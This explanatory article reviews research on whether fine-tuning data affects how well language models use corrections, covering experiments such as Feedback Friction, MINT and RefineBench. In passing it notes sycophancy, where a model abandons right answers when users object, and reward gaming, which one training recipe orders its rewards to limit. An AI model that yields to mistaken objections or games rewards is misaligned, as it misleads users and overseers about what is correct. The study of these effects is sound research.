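# How instruction-tuning and alignment data affect a language model's ability to learn from feedback

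## Feedback, fine-tuning and what data quality means

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers, conversations, and judgments of which answer is better. This data may also affect how much the model changes when someone points out a mistake. Feedback uptake is how much a model changes its output, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in the way the feedback calls for.

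A model's ability to learn from feedback matters, for example, when users correct a chatbot, a coding agent receives the output of failed tests, or developers use ratings for further training. Most research on fine-tuning data, however, measures general performance, such as scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks. A data set can raise those scores without making a model better at using corrections, so it helps to know which of the two each study measured.

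### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the question "Pens come in packs of three for £2. What do 12 pens cost?", it may answer, or it may carry on with another pen question, as a worksheet would. Three kinds of training turn it into something that reliably answers. Here is one record of the data for each, all built on the pens:

| Stage | One training record | What training does with it |
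| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | The question, with the answer "12 pens are four packs, so they cost £8." | Makes that answer more probable after that question |
| Preference tuning | The question, with the £8 answer as the better one and "12 × £2 = £24" as the worse | Raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's |
| Reinforcement learning | The question and a key, 8, but no written answer | Has the model write answers, and makes those that end in 8 more probable |

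Instruction tuning is also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For preference tuning, the standard data format in direct preference optimization (DPO) is a triplet of question, better answer and worse answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists DPO among the three main methods.

Suppose a model being trained with reinforcement learning (RL) writes eight answers to the pens question and gets three right. A checker gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. In its simplest form, a widely used type of RL subtracts the group's average, here 0.375, from each reward. Training then makes each right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.375. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In RL from human feedback (RLHF),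 the reward is instead a score from a second model trained to predict how people rank answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains.

The order of the training stages varies. The open Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable answers, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went directly from instruction tuning to RL. *Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts a 106-billion-parameter base model through one supervised stage and then seven stages of RL. It starts with the rewards that are hardest to game and ends with RLHF, which relies on softer judgments.

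None of the three records in the table contains a critique followed by a revision. A model could go through all three stages on data like this without training on a single example of someone objecting to an answer.

### Two kinds of uptake

Feedback can act on a single conversation (uptake in conversation) or on the model itself (uptake in the weights). The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Telling a model that step 3 of its solution divides by the wrong number redirects that solution but leaves the model unchanged for the next user. A judgment that answer A beats answer B because it covers an edge case can become a preference pair, and training on that pair changes the model for all later conversations.

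Success at one does not establish the other. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RL over two turns: the model answered, a larger model wrote a critique, and the model answered again. Second answers improved. They then tested first answers, with no critique available. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars the model got 35.2% right, against 37.3% for a copy that had trained without any critiques, and on shortest-path puzzles the two came out level at about 38%. The critiques had helped the model revise and had added nothing to what it could do unaided. (A third puzzle type broke the pattern badly, with 95.0% against 12.5%, so this is a tendency and not a law.)

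Fine-tuning can improve a model's first answers without improving its revisions. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using pairs in which a right answer follows either a wrong one or another right one. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 55.0%, but the model had stopped revising. Second-attempt accuracy was also 55.0%, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Before the second attempt, the model was told only that there might be an error, so the experiment tested revision without real feedback.

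*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which describes a method for writing documents into a model's weights, reports that such methods generally perform worse than leaving the information in the prompt. That result concerns documents, and the gap may differ for criticism.

### Forms of feedback

Suppose the model has answered £24 to the question about the pens. From least to most informative, the feedback could be:

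1. A bare verdict: "wrong".
2. A preference: the £8 answer is better than the £24 one.
3. A critique: "You charged £2 for each pen, but £2 buys a pack of three."
4. A full revision: "12 pens are four packs, and four packs at £2 cost £8."

The order of the first two, rewards and preference labels, is somewhat loose. Song and colleagues count each as a single bit of information, but a preference also comes with a second answer that training can move the model towards. Neither shows what went wrong. A critique can locate the error, identify the broken constraint or suggest a fix, and it takes less work to produce than a complete worked answer.

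More informative feedback often helps models more, but not always. When Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with one sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, results got worse in all but one case. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. Models corrected 39.2% of wrong answers when feedback pointed to the faulty step and 48.7% when it was richer. With the richer feedback, they also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

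Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found no such benefit. Verma gave small coding models either a bare notice that their program had failed or the real test output, which included the failing input and the expected and observed values. At three model sizes up to 7 billion parameters, the real output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, none of it statistically significant. Song and colleagues had trained their model on critiques, while Verma used models as released, which may explain part of the difference in results. The tasks and the kind of feedback also differed, so comparing the two studies can't establish whether the training mattered.

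### Five properties of data quality

Papers on fine-tuning often credit "high-quality" data. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, called the term underspecified and tested four simple measures of it. They sorted training examples by each measure, split them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens (words or parts of words), and trained two base models on each third. The length of the answer relative to the prompt best predicted success, which meant predicting held-out text more accurately and scoring higher with a judge model. Neither measures how well a model learns from corrections. The runs also used only one random seed and a tenth of each data set.

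For a study of feedback, it is more useful to split data quality into five properties: correct answers, no formatting errors, diversity, fit to the model being trained, and similarity to the situations where the model will be used. This is because data can have any of these properties without the others.

Correctness is easiest to check when a task has a definite answer. For their reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model could solve it at least once, which removes many questions with broken answer keys. Open-ended data usually has no answer key, so a judge model rates it instead. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to label two large open data sets, Tulu and SmolTalk, and it rated over 80% of the user inputs in both as good or excellent. Those ratings measure how well the requests are phrased, and when a judge model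 rates answers, it can still give a wrong one a high rating.

Formatting faults can do a lot of damage. In preparing its data, the Amazon team repaired malformed reasoning tags, broken system prompts, stray answer suffixes and unfinished final turns, and dropped records that contained no answer to learn from. In later stages, a checker has to find the final answer before it can score it, so if the model has learned a broken format, a correct answer can get no credit.

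A dataset's measured diversity depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. In the same recipe, tasks with tool use make up 39.6% of the supervised examples but only 14.2% of the tokens the model learns from. Mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples and 29.4% of the tokens, because its answers are long. Variety of tasks is also different from variety of answers to one task. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, trained a Llama model on three times as many answers per question without adding new questions, and its average score fell from 36.8 to 31.7.

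The same paper is mainly about how well training answers fit the base model. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to each question from several models, discarded those with wrong results, and kept the ones to which the base model gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 across coding and mathematics benchmarks when trained on these answers, and 38.8 when trained on answers from the strongest model in the pool, which was about fifty times larger. Since both sets had passed the check for correct results, correctness is unlikely to explain the gap. On-policy data extends the idea of fit further, because the model in training writes the answers itself. These results again measure general performance, so they don't show whether well-fitting answers make a model more correctable.

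The last property, resemblance to use, is the one closest to feedback. Djuhera and colleagues found that about 95% of Tulu consists of single exchanges, while about 70% of SmolTalk has several turns. A model trained almost entirely on single exchanges has had few chances to learn how to respond to an objection. However, conversations with more turns do not necessarily contain more objections. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a way to generate training conversations in which users express dissatisfaction by rewording their request. A real user might instead say which line is wrong, or insist that a correct line is wrong.

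What a model learns from a conversation also depends on which words it is trained to produce. In Amazon's supervised stage, the model was trained only on the assistant's replies, about 61% of all tokens, with the user's turns serving as context. If a transcript contains an objection, the model learns to write whatever reply came next, whether that was a careful correction or an apology followed by the same mistake.

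Even good transcripts differ from real use because their messages are fixed in advance. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes fixed dialogues from interactive ones, in which the next message depends on what the model has just said. The survey makes this distinction for evaluation, but it also applies to training. The objections in a recorded conversation respond to the mistakes of whichever model or person wrote the replies, and these may differ from the mistakes of the model being trained.

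### What feedback adds: 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then receives feedback on every answer and tries again. This time it corrects 22 of the 60 wrong answers but gets 4 of the 40 right ones wrong, so it ends with 40 + 22 − 4 = 58 right. In a separate run, the same model tries again without feedback and gets 50 right.

| | Right at first | Right at the end | Net change |
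| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second try with feedback | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Second try without feedback | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Difference due to feedback | | | +8 |

Feedback accounts for 8 points of the 18-point gain, because the model would have gained the other 10 by trying again without feedback.

Two experiments show how much this control matters. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 36.9 points with feedback from the best available teacher model and by 20.7 points when the models simply kept trying, which leaves 16.2 points for the feedback. In Verma's experiment, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with test output than on a single attempt, but another 6.1 points higher with fresh attempts that never showed it its failed program, so the estimated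 effect of feedback was negative. Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a model shown its own failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. It therefore matters whether the control includes the earlier answer.

A stricter control would also test whether the feedback had to address the particular mistake. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studies agents that write control programs. It compares feedback matched to a failure with fixed guidance and with feedback from other failures, and finds about the same rate of recovery with all three, so the benefit in the tested tasks came from general advice.

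The total of 58 also doesn't show the 4 losses. A model that corrected 18 answers and lost none would reach 58 too, and for many purposes it would be better. Kumar and colleagues therefore report corrections and losses separately. Before any extra training, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when asked to check its work. It corrected its answers to 4.6% of all problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. As shares of the answers at risk, that is roughly one wrong answer in ten corrected and three right answers in ten lost. Some studies report the first kind of percentage and some the second, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026), one model corrected 250 errors after looking at more of a video but also overturned 250 right answers, which left its accuracy unchanged. New evidence prompted those revisions, not criticism, but the gains and losses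 are counted the same way.

The control run, a second try without feedback, should also be split into wrong answers corrected and right answers lost. If it reaches 50 by correcting 14 answers and losing 4, all 8 points from feedback are extra corrections. If it instead corrects 22 and loses 12, feedback has produced no extra corrections, and its whole benefit would be that fewer right answers were lost.

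Many experiments cannot show whether feedback makes a model abandon a right answer. Cupiał and colleagues end an episode as soon as the model answers correctly, and Verma counts a task as solved once any attempt passes, so neither study challenges a right answer. Users do object to right answers, and a model that gives in is showing sycophancy, which these scoring rules miss.

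## How much correct feedback models use

If a model gets no better after feedback, the feedback may have been poor, or the model may have failed to use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out poor feedback by showing the correct answer to the model that writes the feedback. They tested only instruction-tuned models, all released between December 2024 and April 2025: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

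### The Feedback Friction experiment

One of their examples concerns Michael, who has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses 2 more on Wednesday. The experiment runs like this:

1. The model under test, called the solver, answers the question. It works out that 58 − 23 = 35, but then takes the 2 away from 58 and answers 56.
2. A feedback writer, GPT-4.1 mini in the main runs, receives the question, the solver's attempts so far, the correct answer and, where the data set has one, a full worked solution. It points out that the solver should have subtracted 2 from 35.
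3. A filter replaces the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever the feedback gives it away.
4. The solver sees the question again, along with all its attempts and the feedback on each, and gives a new answer.

This repeats until the solver answers correctly or has had ten rounds. The questions came from nine datasets, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), trivia and long multiplication. Only wrong answers go into another round, as in the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, so accuracy can't fall.

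Masking the answer in the feedback prevents a solver from scoring full marks by copying it, but this removes more useful information for some questions than for others. Feedback on a mathematics problem can still explain every step, but a trivia question involves little beyond the answer itself, and a model that never learned a name may be unable to work it out from hints.

Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on the Llama models: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, a critique the model wrote itself after seeing the correct answer, and a critique by GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the bare statement, and 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points higher. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so retrying can't explain the difference.

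### Target accuracy and the shortfall

Even with the best feedback, every solver levelled off. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. To measure how far the solvers fell short, Jiang and colleagues used a "target accuracy", the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback it received.

The paper gives no formula for the target, but it refers to a classification of the errors left at the end and notes that poor feedback lowers the target, which suggests a calculation like this. Suppose a solver has answered 80 of 100 questions correctly after ten rounds. It missed 14 of the other 20 despite clear and correct feedback, 5 because the feedback was poor, and 1 for some other reason. An ideal model would have answered those 14 correctly too, so the target is 94% and the solver is 14 percentage points short.

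The best models ended 15–25% below target on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME shortfall is roughly five to seven problems.

The GPQA result is more surprising than its size suggests, because each question has only four options. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if the feedback was only "wrong". Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the models often kept choosing the same one or two options. Lack of subject knowledge can't explain this, since eliminating rejected options doesn't require any.

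In other tasks, inability seems a more likely explanation. Both versions of Claude came close to 100% accuracy on ordinary five-digit multiplication. On the same kind of problem in base 16, no solver got above 20% after ten rounds, although the feedback listed the intermediate products and hid only the final sum. The models may have accepted the corrections and still been unable to do the arithmetic.

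### What the leftover errors show

Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, read the full record of each question that the two Claude versions never solved and decide what had gone wrong. It put most failures down to feedback resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and correct but the solver did not act on it:

| Question set | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
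| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

It attributed most of the remaining failures to poor feedback. Two people labeled a sample of errors by hand, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96% of the time. So these records very likely include many cases where a model got good feedback and still answered wrong again.

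The classification is much weaker evidence about why that happened. o4-mini was given separate labels for a problem beyond the model's knowledge and for a model that doesn't follow feedback, but the two can look the same in a transcript. If a solver is told that its third step is wrong and then gets that step wrong again, it may have ignored the correction or been unable to carry it out. Some of the percentages also rest on very few questions. For example, the 85.7% for GPQA would result from six failures out of seven. And o4-mini classified only Claude's errors, so the shares may be different for the Llama models.

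### Possible causes of resistance

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's familiarity with a topic and its resistance to feedback. They tested this with trivia questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for familiarity. Harder problems didn't produce more resistance either. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although its initial accuracy was lower. The questions that models kept getting wrong also mostly differed from model to model. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, only 6.9% were failed by all three. The overlap was largest on AIME, at 35.7%.

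The researchers measured a model's confidence in two ways. The average probability of the words in its first answer did not predict how much it would improve, but semantic entropy did. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question many times. If it always answers 56, in whatever words, the entropy is zero. If it splits evenly between 56 and 33, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Models improved least on questions with low entropy, where they kept giving the same answer. The two measures can differ because a model may consistently give the same answer but have many ways of phrasing it, each with a low probability.

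This link doesn't prove that confidence makes a model reject feedback. A model whose answers vary has more chances to find the right one in ten rounds, even if it ignores the feedback. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare retries with and without a critique at each level of entropy.

When asked whether they understood the feedback and had changed their minds, the models said yes more than 95% of the time, but these answers did not indicate whether they would use the feedback. For example, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. It assumed that the region of such points was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. The feedback explained that the region's edges are generally slanted. Scout agreed and described the slanted edges correctly, but answered 1/4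 again.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop the Llama 4 models from repeating their old answers. Making the output more random in each round helped very little. They got better results by generating 25 answers, discarding any the model had already tried, and picking one of the rest, but accuracy remained below target on every data set. Repetition therefore explains part of the models' resistance to feedback, but preventing it doesn't ensure that they reach the right answer.

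### Feedback from real users

The feedback in these experiments came from a model with an answer key, which users rarely have. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted messages from real chatbot conversations in which users complained, such as by rephrasing a request or pointing out an error. They used a model to remove complaints that only expressed a personal preference. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. About 48% of the complaints remained.

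Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B (April 2025) then each revised the criticized answers, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model judged whether each revision had fixed the issue. The researchers ran the same comparison on answers in which they had planted an error, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition in a program. The last column below is the gain from feedback divided by the share of issues the model left unfixed without feedback.

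| Type of case | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain as a share of what was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead, which produce nearly the same share. On real complaints, the smaller model gained more percentage points (27 versus 19), but it had far more left to fix and used the feedback less fully.

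Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of the planted errors when told only that something was wrong, 92.8% when told what the problem was, and 95.6% when told how to fix it. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-8B were 59.5%, 65.9%, and 80.8%. Telling it what the problem was added 6.4 percentage points, and telling it how to fix the problem added another 14.9.

The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. The judge also checked whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favors the revision written with the complaint in view. If a user's complaint was mistaken, a model that followed it could still count as fixing the issue. I would therefore treat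 the 89% as measuring compliance more than correctness.

When a judge model chose the better of two revisions, it often passed over the one that fixed the problem, which may explain why some earlier studies found user feedback unhelpful. Among real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved only with feedback, the judge preferred the resolved answer in just 34% of cases. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, and the judge seemed to favor them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had made a similar comparison with a reward model and found that answers rewritten from scratch beat those that used the feedback. An overall preference score can therefore fail to show that a model used feedback, even when a check of the specific issue would show it.

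### Guided and unguided revision

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. After the first answer, a model gets four chances to revise. In guided revision, it receives the criteria its answer failed. In unguided revision, it gets no feedback and may revise its answer or keep it. The models below were released between July 2024 and August 2025.

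| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After guided revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Unguided revision changed the models' pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, so almost all of the improvement in the last column depends on the feedback. Of the eight open models with at least 70 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90% with guidance, so the abstract is too generous in describing large open models as nearly perfect. Good first answers didn't guarantee good use of feedback, since GPT-5 started far ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and finished almost 20 points behind it.

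Much of the difficulty is knowing what to fix. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which criteria it had failed, it reached 75.8%, which is 44.5 points above unguided revision and 18.9 below guided revision. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2% in the same test. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the criteria handled that half well but still struggled with the rest.

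These scores are higher than many of those in *Feedback Friction* partly because the feedback is different. RefineBench gives the model the criteria that will decide its grade. The researchers derived many of them from a reference answer, so a criterion can come close to specifying what the model should write. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues masked the answer. RefineBench mostly measures how well models carry out explicit requests for changes, while *Feedback Friction* mostly measures how well they work out a correct answer from an explanation of their mistake.

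### Why a large gain can leave a large shortfall

Feedback can raise a model's score a lot and still leave it far below the target. In RefineBench, guidance raised GPT-5's score by about 50 points, but 21% of the problems remained unsolved.

More rounds don't necessarily close the gap, because the errors that remain are not a random sample of those at the start. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and feedback corrects a third of them in the first round. If every error had the same one-in-three chance of correction in each round, only about one would be left after ten rounds:

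60 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1

Suppose instead that 40 of the errors each have a 50% chance of being corrected in each round, and the other 20 are never corrected. The first round again corrects 20 errors on average, but after ten rounds about 20 are left, and the model's accuracy has levelled off at 80%. We couldn't distinguish these two models after a single round of feedback. The curves in *Feedback Friction* rise quickly and then flatten, which looks much more like the second case.

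### Tests on newer models

Models released up to early 2026 show the same mixture of improvement and resistance. *Seq@K* (2026) includes a task in which the model should decline an off-topic question. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, answered the question. After feedback, it changed other parts of its response but failed the same criterion in all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. Some revisions in *Seq@K* addressed all of the feedback but failed because they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had met. Checking only whether the model followed the feedback would not reveal this problem, which is different from resistance.

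*CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use tools while obeying many constraints, and gives them detailed feedback whenever they violate one. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was much better than the other models at correcting itself, but in general models did not fully correct their violations, particularly of constraints on behavior and on the form of the response.

More detailed feedback can even lower scores. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the planning puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) with its best combination of prompt and feedback. When a different prompt asked it to reason step by step, it did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative. No type of feedback helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than simply asking it to continue.

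Some of the resistance to feedback may come from models copying their earlier output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that call software tools. After a failed call, the models' most probable next output was the identical call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call in the transcript, whatever message followed it. This resembles the anchoring that Verma described in small coding models. The result may not carry over to larger models, although *Seq@K* also found DeepSeek and Qwen models resubmitting identical programs after a failure.

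None of these results covers a model released in the second half of 2026, so they may understate how well the newest models can use feedback.

### Differences between models and their training

Models with similar initial scores can differ widely in how much they improve with feedback. In RefineBench, Qwen2.5 72B started at 8.5% and reached 88.1% with guidance, while Llama 3.1 405B started at 6.1% and reached only 64.9%, despite being more than five times larger. Training data could explain the gap, but the two models also differ in architecture, developer and training method.

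Training a model to reason doesn't reliably make it better at using feedback. Of two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the one trained to answer directly reached 89.5% with guidance, while the one trained to reason at length before answering reached 77.5%. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found the opposite in code repair, where the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over several rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often stalled after one or two. *CCTU* found that turning on extended reasoning helped some models correct themselves and made others worse, perhaps because the extra reasoning reinforced a mistaken approach.

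None of these studies varied only the training data, so none can show that the data caused the resistance. Jiang and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as the most promising remedy, but training such large models was too expensive for them to try either.

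## What instruction tuning does to a model's use of feedback

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared how base models and their tuned versions used the same help on MINT, a benchmark of tasks that take several turns to solve. They concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF generally hurt a model's ability to use feedback. Their figures support a narrower claim, and faults in the tuning data may explain part of the effect.

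### The MINT experiment

MINT contains 586 tasks from eight older datasets: 316 reasoning problems, 136 programming problems and 134 household tasks in a text-only simulator. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns, because they wanted tasks that need some back and forth.

A model gets up to five turns per task. In each turn it can run Python code and read the output, or propose a solution, and it may propose two solutions in all. The researchers tested each model under two conditions:

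- Without written feedback, a simulated user says only "Your answer is wrong" if the first solution fails.
- With written feedback, GPT-4 also comments on the model's work along the way.

The gain from feedback is the success rate with GPT-4's comments minus the success rate without them. Both conditions include retries, program output and the bare verdict.

The gain from feedback depends partly on who writes the comments. GPT-3.5 scored 15.2 points higher with GPT-4's comments, but 14.0 points lower with comments from the tuned LLaMA-2-70B. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its success rate fell from 69.5% to 68.8%. Cupiał and colleagues later found that the model receiving the feedback mattered more than the one giving it, although the choice of giver still made a difference for any given recipient. Annotators rated GPT-4's comments as at least as helpful as human ones 91.2% of the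 time.

The table below gives all nine comparisons of a base model with a tuned version. The tuned LLaMA-2 models were trained with RLHF, and the others only with supervised tuning. Vicuna is LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Base: success without → with comments | Gain | Tuned: success without → with comments | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
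| CodeLLaMA-7B | 4.3% → 16.2% | 11.9 | 8.7% → 25.9% | 17.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 18.4% → 31.9% | 13.5 | 14.5% → 22.4% | 7.8 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 28.2% → 42.7% | 14.5 | 17.1% → 27.3% | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 9.7% → 14.7% | 4.9 | 7.3% → 9.0% | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.5% → 23.2% | 8.7 | 11.9% → 17.6% | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 26.4% → 35.3% | 8.9 | 17.9% → 26.6% | 8.7 |
| Lemur-70B | 26.3% → 33.8% | 7.5 | 37.0% → 43.7% | 6.7 |
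| Vicuna-7B | 9.7% → 14.7% | 4.9 | 12.6% → 21.7% | 9.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.5% → 23.2% | 8.7 | 8.4% → 10.4% | 2.1 |

### A lower score or a smaller gain

"Tuning hurts the use of feedback" could mean that a tuned model scores lower after feedback, or that feedback adds less to its score. After tuning, LLaMA-2-70B's success rate on MINT fell by more than 8 points both with and without GPT-4's comments. Its gain from the comments hardly changed, going from 8.9 points to 8.7, a difference of a single task. Tuning had therefore made the model worse at MINT without making it noticeably worse at using the comments. CodeLLaMA-34B scored lower after feedback and also gained less from it.

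Across the nine pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version had a lower success rate without comments in six and a smaller gain from comments in seven. CodeLLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B improved on both measures. Lemur-70B's success rate without comments rose by more than 10 points, while its gain fell from 7.5 to 6.7 points. There is little sign that the tuned Lemur used comments less well, though, because it had fewer failures left to fix. The gain equals 10.2% of the tasks that the base version failed without comments and 10.6% of those that the tuned version failed. Wang and colleagues suspected that ShareGPT's multi-turn conversations had helped Vicuna-7B and Lemur. Experiments with added conversations test this idea more directly.

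The fall in LLaMA-2-70B's success rate came from household tasks. Without comments, the base version solved 79 of the 134 household tasks and the tuned version solved only 29. Each version solved 76 of the other 452 tasks. The two smaller LLaMA-2 models became better at reasoning problems after tuning, but solved almost none of the household tasks. Some of the 7B model's output was in a format that MINT couldn't read.

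MINT's baseline condition has no comments but still contains some feedback, because the model sees program output and may learn that its first solution was wrong. The tuned LLaMA-2-70B did better than the base version with one turn (4.3% against 1.9%) but worse with five (17.9% against 26.4%). Tuning may have weakened its use of these plainer kinds of feedback. It may also have made the model worse at carrying out a series of actions, which household tasks usually require even when nothing goes wrong. MINT's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

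### Data faults that look like poor uptake

Wang and colleagues noticed that the Vicuna models kept writing a backslash before underscores, which causes a syntax error in Python. They found at least one escaped underscore in 15% of ShareGPT examples, so the models probably learned this from their training data.

CodeLLaMA-Instruct-34B had a different problem. MINT's instructions tell the model to wrap its code in an "execute" tag, but on programming tasks, and only on those, this model always used a "PYTHON" tag instead. Its developers had used the same tag when they generated programming examples for instruction tuning, and the MINT researchers suspected that the model had overfitted to it.

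A formatting error can look like a failure to use feedback. Suppose a program adds a discount when it should subtract it. GPT-4 points this out, and the model corrects the calculation but writes the variable name with an escaped underscore. The program crashes and the task counts as a failure, even though the model did what the feedback asked.

A fault like this can shrink the measured gain even if the model uses feedback just as well. Suppose comments raise a model's success rate from 20% to 40%. If a formatting fault spoils half of its correct answers both with and without comments, the measured rates are 10% and 20%, and the gain falls from 20 points to 10.

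The measured gain can also overstate how much a model learns from feedback. If a comment leads a model to fix its formatting, the gain may be large even though its reasoning is no better. Cupiał and colleagues list format correction among the things that can raise scores over several turns without useful feedback on the task itself. CodeLLaMA-7B may be an example. Its base version solved no reasoning or programming problems without comments, and some of its output was unreadable, so its low starting score partly reflects formatting.

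The effect of the wrong tag on CodeLLaMA-34B is easier to see when its gain is split by type of task. These counts follow from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report:

| Task type | Extra tasks solved with comments, base | Extra tasks solved with comments, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning (316 tasks) | 41 | 17 |
| Household (134 tasks) | 28 | 41 |
| Programming (136 tasks) | 16 | 2 |
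| All 586 tasks | 85 | 60 |

The gain shrank by 25 tasks, 14 of them in programming. Without the programming tasks, the gain falls from 15.3 points to 12.9, a drop about half as large as the original. The tag never appeared on reasoning problems, so it can't explain the loss there. On household tasks, comments helped the tuned model solve more additional tasks than they did for the base model, but the tuned model also had many more failures to recover from.

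### Evidence since MINT

No one seems to have published a rerun of MINT's base and tuned comparisons on newer models. The survey by Li and colleagues cites MINT and another benchmark, MT-Bench-101, as evidence that RLHF often has little or even a negative effect in multi-turn use. MINT supports such a general claim only weakly, because all of its RLHF comparisons use LLaMA-2 models. Wang and colleagues themselves warned that it was hard to draw a conclusion about RLHF in general.

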